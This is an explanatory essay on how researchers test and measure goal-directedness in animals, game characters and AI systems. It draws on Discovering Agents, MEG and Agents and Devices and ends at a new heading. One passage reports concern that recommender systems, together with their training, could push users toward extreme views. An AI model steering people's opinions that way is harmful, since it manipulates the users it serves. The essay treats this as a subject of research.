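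The judges in the navigation studies also could not test their suspicions. They could pause and replay a video, but could not step into the character's path to see whether it would go round them.

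## Judging by changing the situation

A scripted system and one that pursues a goal can behave the same way as long as the usual means of reaching the goal work. If those means fail, the goal-directed system has to find other actions, while the scripted one can only follow the lines its author wrote. A tester who can hold a door shut, or move the person behind it, can therefore check for this difference, which the judges of the navigation videos could not do.

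In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah calls a system goal-directed if there is some goal that lets us predict its behaviour in new circumstances, by working out what would best achieve that goal. He compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and the position and searches through the continuations for the best move, assuming its opponent will also play well. The other has a table with a move for every position. Under the normal rules they play identically. If someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the program with the table keeps choosing moves that build lines and loses to any half-competent opponent.

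But the searching program receives the new rules as an input. If its programmer had built the old rules into the code, it would also keep making lines. A test like this is fair only if the system can find out what has changed.

Shah also worried about trivial goals. The second program behaves exactly as if its goal were to play the moves in its table, and this "goal" predicts its play under any rules. He wanted to exclude goals like this, or like picking actions that start with the letter A, and include goals such as human well-being, but he did not know how to draw the line in theory. In practice, it helps to ask what a tester must know to make predictions from a goal. Someone who has never seen the searching program play can predict its moves from the goal of winning, but needs the table to predict anything from the goal of following it.

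He also considered a more cynical possibility, that we credit a system with a goal mainly when we don't know how it works. OpenAI Five, a program that played the team game *Dota 2*, learned by playing against itself. Someone who knows this can predict that it will cope badly with tricks that never came up in its training, such as standing still to turn invisible, while someone who knows only that it plays to win would expect it to respond sensibly.

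### Four changes to the chase

In the scene at the office, a tester could make four changes, each of which separates a goal from something that resembles it:

1. **Block the route.** Hold the door shut. A pursuer that finds another way in seems to be selecting actions for where they lead. One that keeps pushing seems to be responding to the door.
2. **Move the target.** Let the fugitive slip out of the office into a warehouse. A pursuer that changes course is tracking the fugitive, while one that runs into the empty office was following a fixed route or heading for a place.
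3. **Make the result worthless.** Announce that the alarm was false and nobody needs catching. A pursuer that stops was acting for the result. One that carries on may be following a script or a habit, or may have a different goal from the one the tester had in mind. Psychologists use this change in their devaluation experiments.
4. **Cut the link between action and result.** Put the door on a timer, so that it opens once a minute whatever anyone does to it. A pursuer that was pushing in order to open the door has no more reason to push. If it pushes anyway, the sight of a closed door may be enough to set off the movement.

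The guards' entries below are predictions from how their programs work, not observations of play.

| Change | State-machine guard | Planning guard | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the door | Keeps pushing, unless its author wrote a rule for stuck doors | Kicks the door, then goes in by the window | Tries harder, then looks for another way in |
| Move the fugitive | Follows, because its route search uses the fugitive's current position | Follows, for the same reason | Follows, or guesses where the fugitive will come out |
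| Call off the alarm | Keeps chasing, since none of its rules mentions the alarm | Keeps chasing, unless a developer made the goal's priority depend on the alarm | Usually stops, unless she is enjoying the chase |
| Put the door on a timer | Keeps pushing | Kicks the door, records it as impassable and takes the window; does the same at the next timed door | Usually waits, once she notices the timer or hears about it |

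Holding the door reveals a difference between the two guards, but moving the fugitive does not, because both search for routes. The timer reveals a difference between the planning guard and the player, because the guard never learns that its kicks make no difference.

A tester can easily name the wrong goal, as the player who enjoys the chase shows. Rajcic and Søgaard make this point with a mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese. Its goal could be that piece, any cheese, or just not being hungry. A tester can swap in another piece, or cream cheese, or offer cheese that the mouse can eat only later. Each change rules out some descriptions of the goal, but there is always a more specific one left to test.

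### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turned this kind of experiment into a formal procedure for recognising agents without assuming beforehand which parts of a system make decisions. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

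This definition is stricter than a test of whether a guard goes round to the window, because a single policy can include both pushing an ordinary door and leaving a stuck one. A guard meets the definition only if a change in how doors work would change the policy itself.

Kenton and colleagues' smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, with cheese in one of the outer squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy and it sometimes slips the other way. In the causal graph, D → X → U, the mouse's choice (D) directly influences where it ends up (X), which directly influences whether it gets the cheese (U). Kenton and colleagues then pair each variable with a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the first depends on any variables that directly influence it.

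| Variable | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| D, the mouse's choice | The mouse's decision rule |
| X, its position | The ice: the mouse ends up where it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 |
| U, its payoff (1 with cheese, 0 without) | The placing of the cheese: it is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 |

The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is:

- Right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- Left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

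So the mouse should choose right. If the experimenter lowers *q* to 0.1, the two figures swap and the mouse should choose left. They also swap if he leaves the cheese alone and makes the ice so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25. The mouse should then choose left because it is likely to slide right.

The procedure for finding an agent in the graph runs as follows:

1. Vary one mechanism at a time, hold the rest fixed, and see which others respond. Here the decision rule responds to the ice and to the placing of the cheese, so the experimenter draws an arrow to it from each.
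2. For each of these arrows, cut the variable it comes from off from its effects. To cut position off from payoff, he could hand out the cheese by lottery, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse now has no reason to care about the ice, so the arrow from the ice disappears. Position mattered to it only as a means. Payoff has no further effects in the graph, so there is nothing to cut and the arrow from the cheese remains.
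3. Cut the choice off from its own effects, for instance by carrying the mouse left or right at random whatever it chooses. A mouse that was choosing for the sake of the cheese should stop responding to where the cheese is. If it still turned towards the likelier side, it would not be doing so in order to get there.
4. Look for an arrow that survives step 2 and disappears in step 3. The variable at its receiving end is a decision, and the one at its source is what the decision is for. In this graph they are the mouse's choice and its payoff.

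If no arrow behaves in this way, the procedure reports that the graph contains no agent.

The mouse has to be able to find out about these changes. The experimenter can put it back on the ice repeatedly, keeping each change in place long enough for the mouse to learn. If he moves the cheese only once and the mouse could not have known, its mistake does not count against it. One commenter on *Discovering Agents*, a forum summary of the paper, thought this distinction between lasting changes and single events was too neat for people, who can revise a policy after one event.

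An experimenter can inform a person simply by telling her about the timer on the door. The nearest equivalent for the planning guard is to edit the listed effects of its actions. If a tester deletes the entry that lists opening doors as an effect of kicking, the next search leaves kicking out and the guard's policy changes. With the scripted guard, the tester could only rewrite the response itself.

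Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure recovers the correct graph, assuming that every agent responds optimally to each change and never switches arbitrarily between equally good rules, and that the experimenter can set every mechanism freely. People often miss the best response, so for them the proof is only a guide. The procedure also merges agents that have the same goal. In one example, a robot assists a human and shares her payoff, so the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

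### Which variables to include

The result also depends on which variables the experimenter puts in the graph. Kenton and colleagues show this with the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its reading is correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is its aim. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision. If the experimenter leaves out the reading instead, the blueprint is still the decision, but its aim is to produce a certain kind of thermometer. The researchers consider all three descriptions reasonable because each answers a different question.

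A tester judging a guard could be misled if the graph includes the guard's position but leaves out the fugitive. The procedure may then indicate that the guard wants to be in the office, and the tester would discover the mistake only by letting the fugitive leave.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which proposes a numerical measure instead, objects that the procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only when someone includes the mechanism variables, although the causal model is essentially the same without them. Ryan Carey raised a related difficulty when *Discovering Agents*'s first author, zac_kenton (2022), posted the paper's summary on the AI Alignment Forum. Carey said the definition works well once somebody has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but physical systems don't come already divided. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted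 that such questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition mostly clarified how hard it is to identify agents.

### When the designer does the adapting

A thermostat switches on a heater when a room gets cold. If someone replaces the heater with a machine that cools, the thermostat will still switch the machine on and make the room colder, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooling machine, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as one.

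They treat programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. During training, changing what the program's actions do will lead to a different policy, so they count the training process as an agent. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, the program generally isn't one. The scripted guard is similar, since its author would have written "pull the door" if the doors in his game had opened outwards.

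Considering how a system is created, as well as the system itself, can change a practical judgement about it. Some researchers worried that systems that recommend content might push users towards extreme views, because extreme users are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the system trained on it. The system and its training together would then adapt to how its recommendations change people's opinions, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign of goal-directed influence.

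But if any creation process counts, almost everything passes the test. One of the paper's authors replied to Carey that evolution would have given people other reflexes under other conditions. On this view, a spinal reflex gets its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. He hoped to develop a narrower idea of "proper agents", which adapt without anyone having to redesign, retrain or re-evolve them. This would include a person at the door but not the scripted guard. To apply the narrower idea, a tester has to change the situation after the system is finished and keep its makers from intervening.

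### The wasp and the cricket

The best-known test of this kind involves a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance, leaves it there and goes in again. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, wrote in a 1963 book on the brain that this once happened forty times in a row. Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the passage famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is purely mechanical.

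Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and other wasps in her colony behaved the same way. But in a second colony, after two or three attempts, the wasps seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight into the burrow. Fabre treated these wasps as a minority without explaining why. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later tried the trick on a wasp that hunts grasshoppers, and she too stopped repeating the routine. Wooldridge's probable source described both results in a single paragraph, but he reported only Fabre's forty repetitions.

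| Published | Wasps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis* | Forty repetitions by one wasp; two or three in another colony |
| 1905 | *Sphex ichneumonea*, one wasp on three days | She dragged the prey in after four, four and seven repetitions |
| 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repetitions |
| 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most three or four repetitions |
| 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | Twelve repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons |

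Even the wasps that kept repeating the visit may have had good reason to. Some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so they cannot skip it without learning a new way to turn. Jane Brockmann, who ran the 1985 study, thought the repeated visits almost certainly protected against prey getting stuck in the burrow. If so, a wasp in the loop is following a policy that evolved because it usually serves wasps well.

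An animal's failure in one task is also weak evidence about the rest of its behaviour. *Ammophila adriaansei*, which could repeat itself twenty times, looks after several nests at once. The Dutch researchers who tested it found that a wasp checks the larva and the remaining caterpillars in a nest, then adjusts how many more she brings that day and even the next.

Keijzer suggested two reasons why the story has lasted. The first is that both sides of the debate over whether the human mind is a mechanism can use the wasp, either as a contrast with the mind or as a simple case of it. The second is that the story may appeal to an intuition about control. In one experiment, moving shapes that usually looked alive no longer did so when viewers could start the display themselves. If Keijzer is right, a tester who moves the cricket may see too little purpose in the wasp because the tester controls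 the situation. Heider and Simmel's students made the opposite error when they saw too much purpose in shapes they could only watch.

### How a tester can get it wrong

A script can pass a test because its author foresaw the change. The guard whose developer added a line about the window gets past a held door as well as the planner does. Testing more changes makes it less likely that a script will pass them all this way. If the author's lines covered half the changes a tester might try, the guard would pass one test half the time, but would pass all of five unrelated tests only about 3% of the time. Choosing the changes after the program is finished, without asking its developer for ideas, also helps.

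A system can also cope with a change because the change does not affect it. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should test AI agents by disturbing their surroundings, since systems with equal scores can behave quite differently. But one of their examples shows that the disturbance must be chosen carefully, because a system can be robust without having a goal. Trained programs that controlled walking robots did about as well on standard tests as a simple oscillator, which repeats a fixed rhythm. When the sensor readings became noisy, the trained programs did much worse, but the oscillator carried on as before because it ignores the sensors.

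An observer can just as easily mistake a goal for a script. Fabre could have made this error if he had tested only his first colony, as could Brockmann if she had stopped after catching one of her twelve persistent wasps. A system with a goal may fail to adjust because it has not detected the change or needs more trials to learn from it. Cherep and colleagues draw the general lesson from animal research that failing to find an ability does not prove it is absent.

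A system may also pursue a goal without having the means to reach it. The planning guard gets stuck at the held door if its developer omitted climbing from its list of actions. This excuse has limits, because it would also cover what Rajcic and Søgaard call a cheese-craving stone. A stone cannot move, so it behaves the same whether or not it wants cheese, and we can't use the test to find out which is true. One solution they describe is to measure what a system can do before asking whether it uses those abilities for the goal. For the guard, we could place it outside a building whose only entrance is an open window. If it can't climb in, its failure at the held door is not evidence that it follows a script.

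## Putting a number on goal pursuit

A series of tests produces a record of where the guard went each time and where the fugitive was. Two people can read this record and still disagree about whether the guard was pursuing the fugitive or following a rule. They can partly settle this by calculating how probable the record would be under each explanation. Most methods of this kind go back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that treating something as an agent is a way of predicting it.

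### Dennett's three stances

Dennett described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives the example of a rock sliding down a slope. In principle the same method would predict a person, but nobody could do the calculation. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. This is how people predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, asks what it wants and believes, and expects it to do whatever would best get it what it wants.

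Poplog's *The Intentional Stance* applies these to a computer that plays chess. An engineer may care about the electronics of its circuit board, and a programmer about how the program works. The computer's opponent usually does best to assume that the computer wants to win.

Someone who takes the design stance towards the scripted guard reads the script's line about closed doors and correctly predicts that the guard will keep pushing the held door. Someone who takes the intentional stance wrongly expects it to try the window. Both stances predict that the planning guard will try the window, but the intentional stance takes less work because the observer doesn't need to follow the search step by step.

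Dennett called something an intentional system if people can successfully take the intentional stance towards it. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) quotes him as adding that this success is a practical matter, whether or not the object really has beliefs. But almost any strategy succeeds sometimes, so a tester needs to compare how well this one does with how well the alternatives do.

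### Nine trials out of ten

Suppose an object lies to the left or right of a system at random, and the system then moves to one side. In ten trials it goes to the object nine times. One explanation is that it has the goal of reaching the object and manages this 90% of the time. Another is that it picks a side at random, as if flipping a coin. The probability of the exact sequence of hits and misses under each explanation is:

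- Goal: 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 0.0387
- Coin flip: 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098

The record is therefore about 40 times as probable if the system has the goal as if it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the tester should multiply his earlier odds by this ratio. If he began with odds of 1 to 9 in favour of the goal, he now has odds of about 4.4 to 1, which raises his probability for the goal from 10% to about 82%.

The 90% figure favors the goal because it matches the result so well. A tester who didn't know in advance how competent the system was should average the probability of the result over every success rate from 0 to 100%. That average is 1/110, or 0.0091, which is only about nine times the figure for the coin, so prior odds of 1 to 9 on the goal become roughly even.

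A third explanation is that the system follows the rule "go to the side where the object is" and fails one time in ten. This rule gives every trial the same probability as the goal does, so it also scores 0.0387. If the tester had initially given the goal and the rule 10% each and the coin 80%, he would now give the goal and the rule about 45% each and the coin 9%. Another thousand trials of the same kind would reduce the coin's probability to almost zero but leave the goal and the rule equally probable.

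A new situation can distinguish the goal explanation from the rule explanation. The tester builds a wall, in plain view of the system, so that the only path to an object on the right starts on the left. A move to the left now has probability 0.9 if the system is pursuing the goal and 0.1 if it is following the rule. One such move multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by 9, and three in a row multiply them by 729. Someone who favours the rule can add a clause about walls, but adding it after seeing the result gives him the same unfair advantage as the tester who chose 90% after counting nine hits.

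### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replaced the single goal and the single rule with a whole family of each. A device, in their terms, is a system that the observer describes directly by what it does in response to each input. To describe an agent, the observer names something it tries to maximise and calculates the actions from that. Each description in a family has a weight, and the family's score M is the weighted average of the probabilities that its members give to the observed behaviour. Orseau and colleagues gave the two families equal odds at the start, so Bayes' rule becomes:

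P(agent | behaviour) = M(agents) / (M(agents) + M(devices))

The weights can favour short descriptions. One standard scheme gives a description of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so an explanation ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less probable. This fits the researchers' informal examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained, and Newton's laws predict that path more concisely. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can pick strong moves without searching ahead. "It wants to win at Go" describes the network in one line, far shorter than the huge list of numbers needed to describe it as a device.

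Comparing descriptions by length alone can mislead, because anyone can rewrite an agent description as a device description by including a planner in it. The agent description's advantage can therefore never exceed the length of that planner. Orseau and colleagues suggested also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute, which weakens this effect.

The researchers tested the method by moving a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices could react only to the square in front of the triangle and to its last move, which gives 24 possible situations. With four possible moves in each situation, there are more than 100 trillion fixed rules. Each agent had one of the balloons as its goal and took a best step towards it, except for some proportion of errors. In most of the tests, the researchers averaged over all possible error rates, as in the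 calculation that gave 1/110.

The table gives each family's score as a negative logarithm, so a lower score is better. A difference of one point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| The triangle's path | Devices | Agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
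| Reaches a distant balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 92% |

The clumsy path to the distant balloon still counts as an agent's, because a system without that goal would rarely have reached it. The researchers had to let agents switch goals from time to time to account for the path that changes direction. With a single fixed goal, the agents scored 92.1, far worse than the devices. An observer who allowed the player only one goal would also mistake her for a device when she abandons the chase to make dinner.

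Two of the verdicts depend heavily on which explanations the researchers included. They noted that an observer might say the triangle that turns at walls wants to avoid them, and that this impression fades once the observer sees how simple the rule is. But the only goals in the agent family were the four balloons, so the comparison didn't include avoiding walls as a goal. The random path has a 92% probability of coming from a device only because there was no third family of explanations. An explanation that gave each of the four directions a probability of one quarter at every step would have scored 138.6 and beaten both families.

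Orseau and colleagues also deliberately left out the design stance. This is a large omission for a game character, since a tester with the source code will usually start with that stance.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also builds on Dennett, but asks for a degree where Orseau and colleagues compute the probability of a category. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the amount by which a goal predicts a system's choices better than chance does. The calculation has four steps:

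1. Choose a utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome the system might care about.
2. For every level of success that is possible, find the policy that achieves it while being as random as it can otherwise be. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which explains the name. This step avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence.
3. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts what the system did.
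4. Subtract the score that pure chance would have earned.

In symbols:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and π′ is each policy from step 2 in turn. The letter d is a choice, s is what the system had observed when it made that choice, and n is the number of options it had. E_π is the average over what the system does, and the sum runs over all its decisions.

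Suppose a mouse finds cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random policy scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference between the two scores, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that chooses at random has a MEG of 0.

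The system that found its object in nine trials out of ten has a MEG of 0.368 per trial if its true success rate is 90%. Over ten trials this adds up to 3.68, which is the natural logarithm of 39.7, the likelihood ratio from the worked example, so MEG expresses the same kind of evidence on a logarithmic scale.

MEG measures evidence that behaviour isn't accidental, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. An easy goal earns a low score for the same reason. One test used a grid where a walker had to reach a goal in one corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square. With three goal squares, which many more policies would reach, the best policy for the new task scored only 16.8, and with four it scored 18.9. When a program searched for the utility function that best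 fitted the behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The walker had always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one described its behaviour better. A tester who describes a guard's goal too broadly would likewise give the guard too low a score.

A tester can also inflate the score by choosing the wrong variables. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if its "goal" can be to produce its own actions. This is the trivial goal that Shah worried about with his table of noughts-and-crosses moves. The researchers avoid it by defining goals over other things, such as where the system ends up. But if a guard's choices affect the capture only through the guard's position, MEG will be at least as high for position as for capture, so a high score for reaching the office doesn't show that reaching the office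 is the guard's goal.

MEG also covers only the situations in which the tester observed the system. The rule "go to the side where the object is" and the goal of reaching the object get the same score unless the tester also observes the system with a wall in the way. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* calls this the measure's main drawback and leaves computing MEG across deliberate changes to the situation for later work.

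### Comparing a policy with random ones

Computing MEG can be too slow for large systems. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a cheaper measure. They start from two ways of producing policies. One picks a policy at random. The other invents a random reward function and then finds a policy that does nearly as well as possible at it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio of the probabilities that each method would have produced it:

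G(π) = P(π | optimised for some reward) / P(π | picked at random)

The researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into groups, to tell the two kinds of policy apart, which avoids calculating these probabilities directly. If both kinds are equally common and the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from optimisation, then G = 0.8/0.2 = 4. A second version puts the reward in only a few places, because doing well there requires accounting for distant consequences.

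Xu and Rivera tried this on 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten states and four possible actions. The most useful clue was whether the policy took actions that left it in the same state. High-scoring policies did so less often and could reach more states. A guard that pushes a held door forever is stuck in this kind of loop. Xu and Rivera also ran a preliminary version on the internal activity of language models.

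Game characters can easily outscore random policies, since no developer writes a script by picking actions at random. A guard whose author had added a line about the window might well get a high score, because the author had done the optimising for it.

### No cheese, and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, tested such measures on awkward cases. In one, the mouse is looking for cheese in a grid that has none. Every path is then equally good, so a mouse searching hard and a mouse wandering about both have a MEG of zero. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. They argue that whether the mouse's choices count as affecting the outcome depends on how the tester sets up the model.

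MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, so its defenders can accept a score of zero in both cases. The test gives no information about the goal, as with the stone that cannot move, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* states that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

The case of two mice is harder. Both want the same cheese and each can see what the other does. If one turns away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and that depends on what the second mouse thinks the first expects. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that methods for such games exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The scene at the office is such a game, since the person behind the door will stop leaning on it if she expects the pursuer to use the window. The exponential growth is a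 serious practical limit on scoring behaviour in a real game, though it doesn't show that the players have no goals.

They object to looking inside a system because two systems can pursue the same goal with quite different internal workings. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then tested whether another program could tell which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers set by training. The program did no better than chance. This does not directly refute Xu and Rivera's method, because their classifier for language models used the activity that the weights produce rather than the raw weights. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow has no internal state that stands for cheese.

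Rajcic and Søgaard want to keep these measures. They take a score to show how well a system fits a particular model, and ask researchers to state that model's assumptions.

### Four choices behind a verdict

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that nobody can judge whether something is an agent at all without first making several choices. Together, these choices form what they call a reference frame. They start from a common definition with four conditions, and argue that each one requires a choice:

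- **A boundary separates the agent from its surroundings.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which may count as part of her or as part of the world, depending on what she is doing.
- **The agent is the source of its actions.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not, while a bird that flaps its wings is. In a causal model, the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes.
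- **It has a goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees". Every possible behaviour also fits a reward of zero for everything, since no action could then do better than any other.
- **It adapts.** A policy that responds differently to different inputs seems adaptive, but one can also call it fixed, because it always gives the same response to the same input.

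The planning guard in *F.E.A.R.* illustrates the first and last of these. A separate route search found the way round to the window, and the planner acted on the result. The guard found the detour only if its boundary includes that search as well as the planner. The guard adapts in the sense that it changes its route, but its complete policy stays the same throughout the game.

Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, without a formal proof, that these choices are arbitrary. Some frames are still more useful than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers could select a frame by how well it predicts or explains a system, which is Dennett's criterion, but they don't settle which selection principles are defensible.

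### A test that ignores behaviour

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective, so that it can no longer be an objective feature of a system. They also distrust behaviour as evidence. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, and a system may behave like an agent while something quite different goes on inside. They therefore look at how a system processes its input, and sort systems into three classes:

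| Class | How it turns input into output | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| I | It scales the current input and remembers nothing | A simple thermostat switch |
| II | It applies a fixed transformation, but can remember earlier input | A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage it has received |
| III | Its own earlier outputs change the transformation | A memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity |

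The simplest system in Class III follows two equations, in which I is the input, R the output and T the transformation (random noise left out):

R_t = T_t[I_t]

T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

Classes I and II lack the second equation, which updates the transformation after every output according to a rule G. In simulations, Kagan and colleagues fed all three examples a repeating signal and plotted output against input. The thermostat produced two straight lines, the ordinary memristor retraced the same loop, and the adjustable memristor's loop slowly drifted.

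They propose that only systems in Class III can be agents, although being in Class III is not enough. Both guards would presumably fail this standard, because neither program changes as a result of what the guard does. The human player meets it because she can learn from her failures.

The classes still depend partly on the observer's frame. The rule G is fixed, so if an observer counts the adjustable memristor's sensitivity as part of its memory, the component applies one unchanging transformation to its input and memory, and belongs in Class II. An engineer has a good reason to treat the sensitivity separately, because it changes much more slowly than the rest of the memory. But doing so is a decision about what counts as adapting, the same decision that Abel and colleagues describe.

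### What depends on the observer

In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasted two views of belief. On one view, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that an observer can guess at. On the other, it is more like having style or talent, which is a matter of interpretation. If agency depends on a frame, it may seem more like style than like a virus.

Dennett thought that interpretation could still reveal something objective. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which he imagined Martians who could predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index from the movements of particles, without treating people as having beliefs. He held that they would still miss the patterns in human behaviour that appear only from the intentional stance. Similarly, a Martian who computed every current in a games console would know which way the guard was about to move,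 but might not notice that the guard finds another way to the fugitive whether the obstacle is a held door, a locked gate or a fallen bookcase.

*Agency in Physics* (2020) gives a similar account of how physicists use the word "agent". Calling something an agent means describing events while leaving out the physical causes that act on it. A person may freely push a piston and compress a gas, or wind may push a mass of air down a mountainside and compress it. A physicist can treat either the person or the wind as an outside agent, and this choice does not affect how the gas behaves.

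A statement such as "this system is 82% likely to have a goal" is incomplete without the rival explanations, the odds the tester gave them beforehand and the variables the tester measured. In the worked example, adding the rule as a rival explanation lowered the figure to 45%.

Testers who start from different lists or different odds still can't get any figure they like. Once they agree on which explanations to compare, the record determines how much each tester should change his odds. Suppose a sceptic started with odds of 1 to 999 for the goal over the coin flip, where the first tester started with 1 to 9. After ten trials, the sceptic's odds are still about 25 to 1 against the goal. If the system continues at the same rate and finds the object in 27 of 30 trials, the odds in favour of the goal become about 62 to 1 for the sceptic and about 6,900 to 1 for the first tester.

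The frame also matters much less for some questions about the mechanism. A programmer can read the planning guard's code to find the search and see when it runs, however likely anyone thinks it is that the guard has a goal. Scores based on behaviour can't replace this check, because a system may count as an agent on this measure whether it works out its answers or has them stored. For example, it is natural to say that AlphaGo's network "wants to win" even when it picks each move without looking ahead.

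## Stored answers and computed answers

A guard that finds a way around every door a tester holds shut may be searching for its routes, or its author may have written down an answer for every blocked door in the game. In the second case, the guard uses a lookup table, which lists an answer for every possible input so that nothing has to be worked out. Shah's table for noughts and crosses failed when someone reversed the rules, but a longer table could have covered the reversed game too, and no test of behaviour can expose a table that covers every possible input.

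### An hour with Aunt Bertha

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a table of this kind for conversation. He wanted to refute the view that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, which is a refined version of Turing's test. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. His machine works like this:

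1. Programmers list every series of sentences that people could type in an hour. The list is finite, because English has a finite number of words and an hour allows only so much typing.
2. They keep each series that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence.
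4. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

The judge cannot expose the machine, because the programmers prepared a reply to anything she might type. Block nevertheless thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, even if we know everything the system would have done in other circumstances.

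One objection is that the same could be said of any machine, since somebody programmed it. Block replied that if his machine makes a pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could make a pun nobody had thought of, and the pun would be its own. He admitted he could not say exactly what kind of processing intelligence requires.

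Block did not think that working out an answer on the spot was enough to make a machine intelligent. He imagined a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in a person's body and uses the result to type whatever she would have typed. The computer looks nothing up, but Block thought it was probably not intelligent, because it would be calculating the movements of particles rather than thinking about the conversation.

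*Behaviorism and psychologism* claims that Block's argument is unsound, and that his machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. A defender of Block could ask which feature of that behaviour shows this, since Block stipulated that every reply is sensible.

### The size of the table

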